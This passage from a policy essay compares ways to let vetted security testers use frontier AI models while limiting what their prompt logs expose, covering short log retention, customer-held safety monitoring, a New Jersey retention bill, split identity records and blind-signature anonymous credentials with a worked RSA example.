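Keeping logs for less time reduces what anyone can obtain from them. If a tester completes one project a week and none of her prompts is flagged, a 30-day log covers about four projects and a two-year log covers 104. But with a 30-day log, investigators who discover a break-in after two months will find the attacker's prompts gone.

Companies can't easily delete all data immediately because, as Anthropic points out, some attacks show up only across many requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the logs stay in the customer's own cloud account and Anthropic's software searches them for signs of serious misuse. Flags go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to read the prompts. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible organisations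 can use the Fable models with no data retention until the system is ready.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, Private Safety Processing, for customers whose prompts OpenAI has agreed not to keep. OpenAI learns only the type and severity of a suspected problem. If it restricts an account, the customer can choose to share the prompts to show that the work was legitimate. OpenAI still keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse, for human review. It can also withdraw the arrangement for particular models, after written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks.

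These systems protect a company's secrets from its AI supplier better than they protect an employee from her employer. If a bank's in-house tester triggered a flag, it would go to the bank's security team, and a court could order the bank to produce her prompts. Both systems are for business customers, so most independent testers can't use them.

Anthropic also reduces the need to vet people by giving them less control over the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a tool that scans a customer's code with Mythos 5 and returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes. The user can't prompt Mythos to write an exploit. This suits people repairing their own software, but a red-teamer needs to choose the prompts.

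### New Jersey's two-year limit

A bill in New Jersey, A5607, would generally forbid companies to keep chat logs for more than two years. Giella (2026) reports in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* that it would also ban selling logs and restrict their use for advertising, training and profiling. Violations could cost $5,000 each, and affected users could sue for actual damages. Members introduced the bill on 5 October 2026. Two weeks later a committee approved it 5–1, with one abstention. It then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, where it remained in mid-November.

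The two-year limit wouldn't affect prompts that a company already deletes after 30 days. It would matter more for consumer accounts, because Anthropic can keep those conversations for five years. But an official or a hostile litigant could still find most of a tester's recent work in two years of logs. A limit on chat logs also wouldn't necessarily apply to passport scans.

### Keeping the name apart from the prompts

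Persona already holds the passport scans and Anthropic holds the prompts, but Anthropic can view the scans. Under a stricter arrangement, Persona would store each user's name with a random number, Anthropic would store that user's prompts with the same number, and neither company could open the other's records. A thief would have to break into both companies to learn who wrote which prompts.

This would also limit broad searches. If the police demanded every request for a particular exploit, they would receive a list of numbers. They would then have to justify asking for each name, and might do so only for the two accounts that had mentioned the hospital.

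An agreement between the companies to connect a name with prompts only after a court order wouldn't override the law. If a subpoena is enough to get a name from Persona, Persona must comply. A statute could require a judge's approval. Alternatively, the companies could encrypt the link with two keys, one held by Persona and the other by an independent trustee, so that both keys would be needed to read it. An official who subpoenaed only Persona would get nothing readable, but a court could order both to use their keys when there was good evidence of a crime.

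### An anonymous credential, step by step

An anonymous credential goes further because nobody keeps a link between the name and the account. It relies on a "blind signature", which the cryptographer David Chaum described in 1982. This is like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, so that the signature reaches the page inside without the signer seeing what is on it.

Suppose a professional association agrees to act as the issuer for security testers.

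1. The tester shows the association her passport and two of her past flaw reports.
2. Her computer picks a random number, the token, and disguises it with a second random number.
3. The association signs the disguised token and records that she has had her one token for the year.
4. Her computer removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original token.
5. She sends the token and signature to the AI company when she opens an account. The company checks the signature and learns that the association approved this person, but not who she is.

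The mathematics can use RSA, a common encryption method. The association publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. It chooses them so that raising a number to the power d and then to the power e gives back the original number, if one keeps only the remainder after dividing by N. With m for the token and r for the disguise, the steps are

disguised token = m × rᵉ

association's signature on it = (m × rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ × r

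signature after removing the disguise = mᵈ

company's check: (mᵈ)ᵉ = m

This can be checked with small numbers. Let N be 33, e be 3 and d be 7, with a token of 5 and a disguise of 2. The tester sends the remainder when 5 × 2³ = 40 is divided by 33, which is 7. The association raises 7 to the seventh power and gets a remainder of 28. The tester divides 28 by 2 to get 14. The company cubes 14 to get 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5, the original token. The association has seen only 7 and 28, while the company has seen only 5 and 14. Even if they compared records, they couldn't match the two pairs, because a different disguise would have turned another token into 7. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and add protection against forgery.

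### What the credential costs

The company can still ban the account, and because the association signs only one token per person each year, a banned tester can't return the next day. The company can also see patterns across her prompts, since they all come from one account. Using a fresh token for every session would give her more privacy, but the company couldn't connect the hundreds of small variations that reveal some attacks.

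Using tokens weakens tracing the most. If someone used the account to attack a hospital, the company could give the police the prompts under a warrant, but not a name. The association could list everyone who had received a token, perhaps 4,000 people, but couldn't say which of them owned the account. The police would need other evidence, such as a seized laptop. An attacker who knew this would also be less afraid of being caught, which weakens the deterrent that Wybitul expects from identification. Someone could also sell or lose a token, though people can lend a verified account too.

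### How someone could still identify her

Payment is the simplest way to identify a tester who uses an anonymous token. OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for individuals require a paid plan, and an ordinary credit card gives the company a way to find her name. To stay anonymous, she would need a payment method that didn't identify her. Her network address could also lead the company to her home or office.

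A researcher's prompts may reveal who she is. She might paste in code that contains her employer's name, or describe a flaw she later publishes. Her writing style is another clue. In 2012, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues compared anonymous blog posts with the work of 100,000 authors and identified the right author about a fifth of the time. Short prompts contain less evidence than blog posts, but a year of them might be enough to identify her.

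A government could also put pressure on the issuer. The list of token holders is a list of people interested in dangerous subjects, and if only six people hold a token for pathogen research, anonymity among them gives little protection. Officials might order the association to sign each person's token with a different key so that the AI company could tell the users apart. Testers could detect this if the association had to publish a single key for everyone. A later law could still ban blind signatures, but it wouldn't reveal who owned the existing tokens.

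Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers anonymous credentials in its security programmes. Kimery (2026) reports in *AI fraud accelerates US’ shift toward cryptographic digital identity* that Congress, the Treasury and NIST (the federal standards agency) are promoting identity checks based on cryptography. That could make credentials easier to issue, but cryptographic credentials aren't necessarily anonymous. For example, a digitally signed driving licence can reveal its holder's name, just as a plastic one does.

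### The designs compared

| Design | Can investigators trace misuse? | What data remains exposed? | Which researchers does it exclude? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified account with stored prompts | Usually, unless someone stole the account | Name and prompts | Anonymous testers and people without accepted documents |
| University vouching | Yes, through the university | Prompts at the company, names at the university | Independents, unless another body vouches for them |
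| Name and prompts kept apart | Yes, with both holders' cooperation | The same data, but harder to combine | The same people as a verified account |
| Deletion after 30 days | Only if someone acts in time | Recent and flagged prompts, and the name | Nobody extra |
| Logs held by the customer | Yes, through the customer | Prompts at the employer, some flags at the AI company | Most individuals |
| Anonymous credential | Only through other clues | Prompts without a verified name, and the issuer's list | People the issuer rejects |

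Companies can combine these designs. For example, a university could vouch for a laboratory, and the AI company could delete the laboratory's prompts after 30 days. If someone noticed misuse before then, investigators could still trace it to a name.

The right choice depends on how much harm an untraceable user could do. For work on pathogens, a company could reasonably insist on being able to trace the user, but store the name separately from the prompts until a judge approved linking them. An anonymous credential would suit someone who repeatedly tests whether a chatbot's safeguards fail in Swahili, because the company mainly needs a way to cut off her access if she misuses the system. Keeping a copy of her passport as well would add little protection for the public and might discourage her from reporting the next failure she finds.
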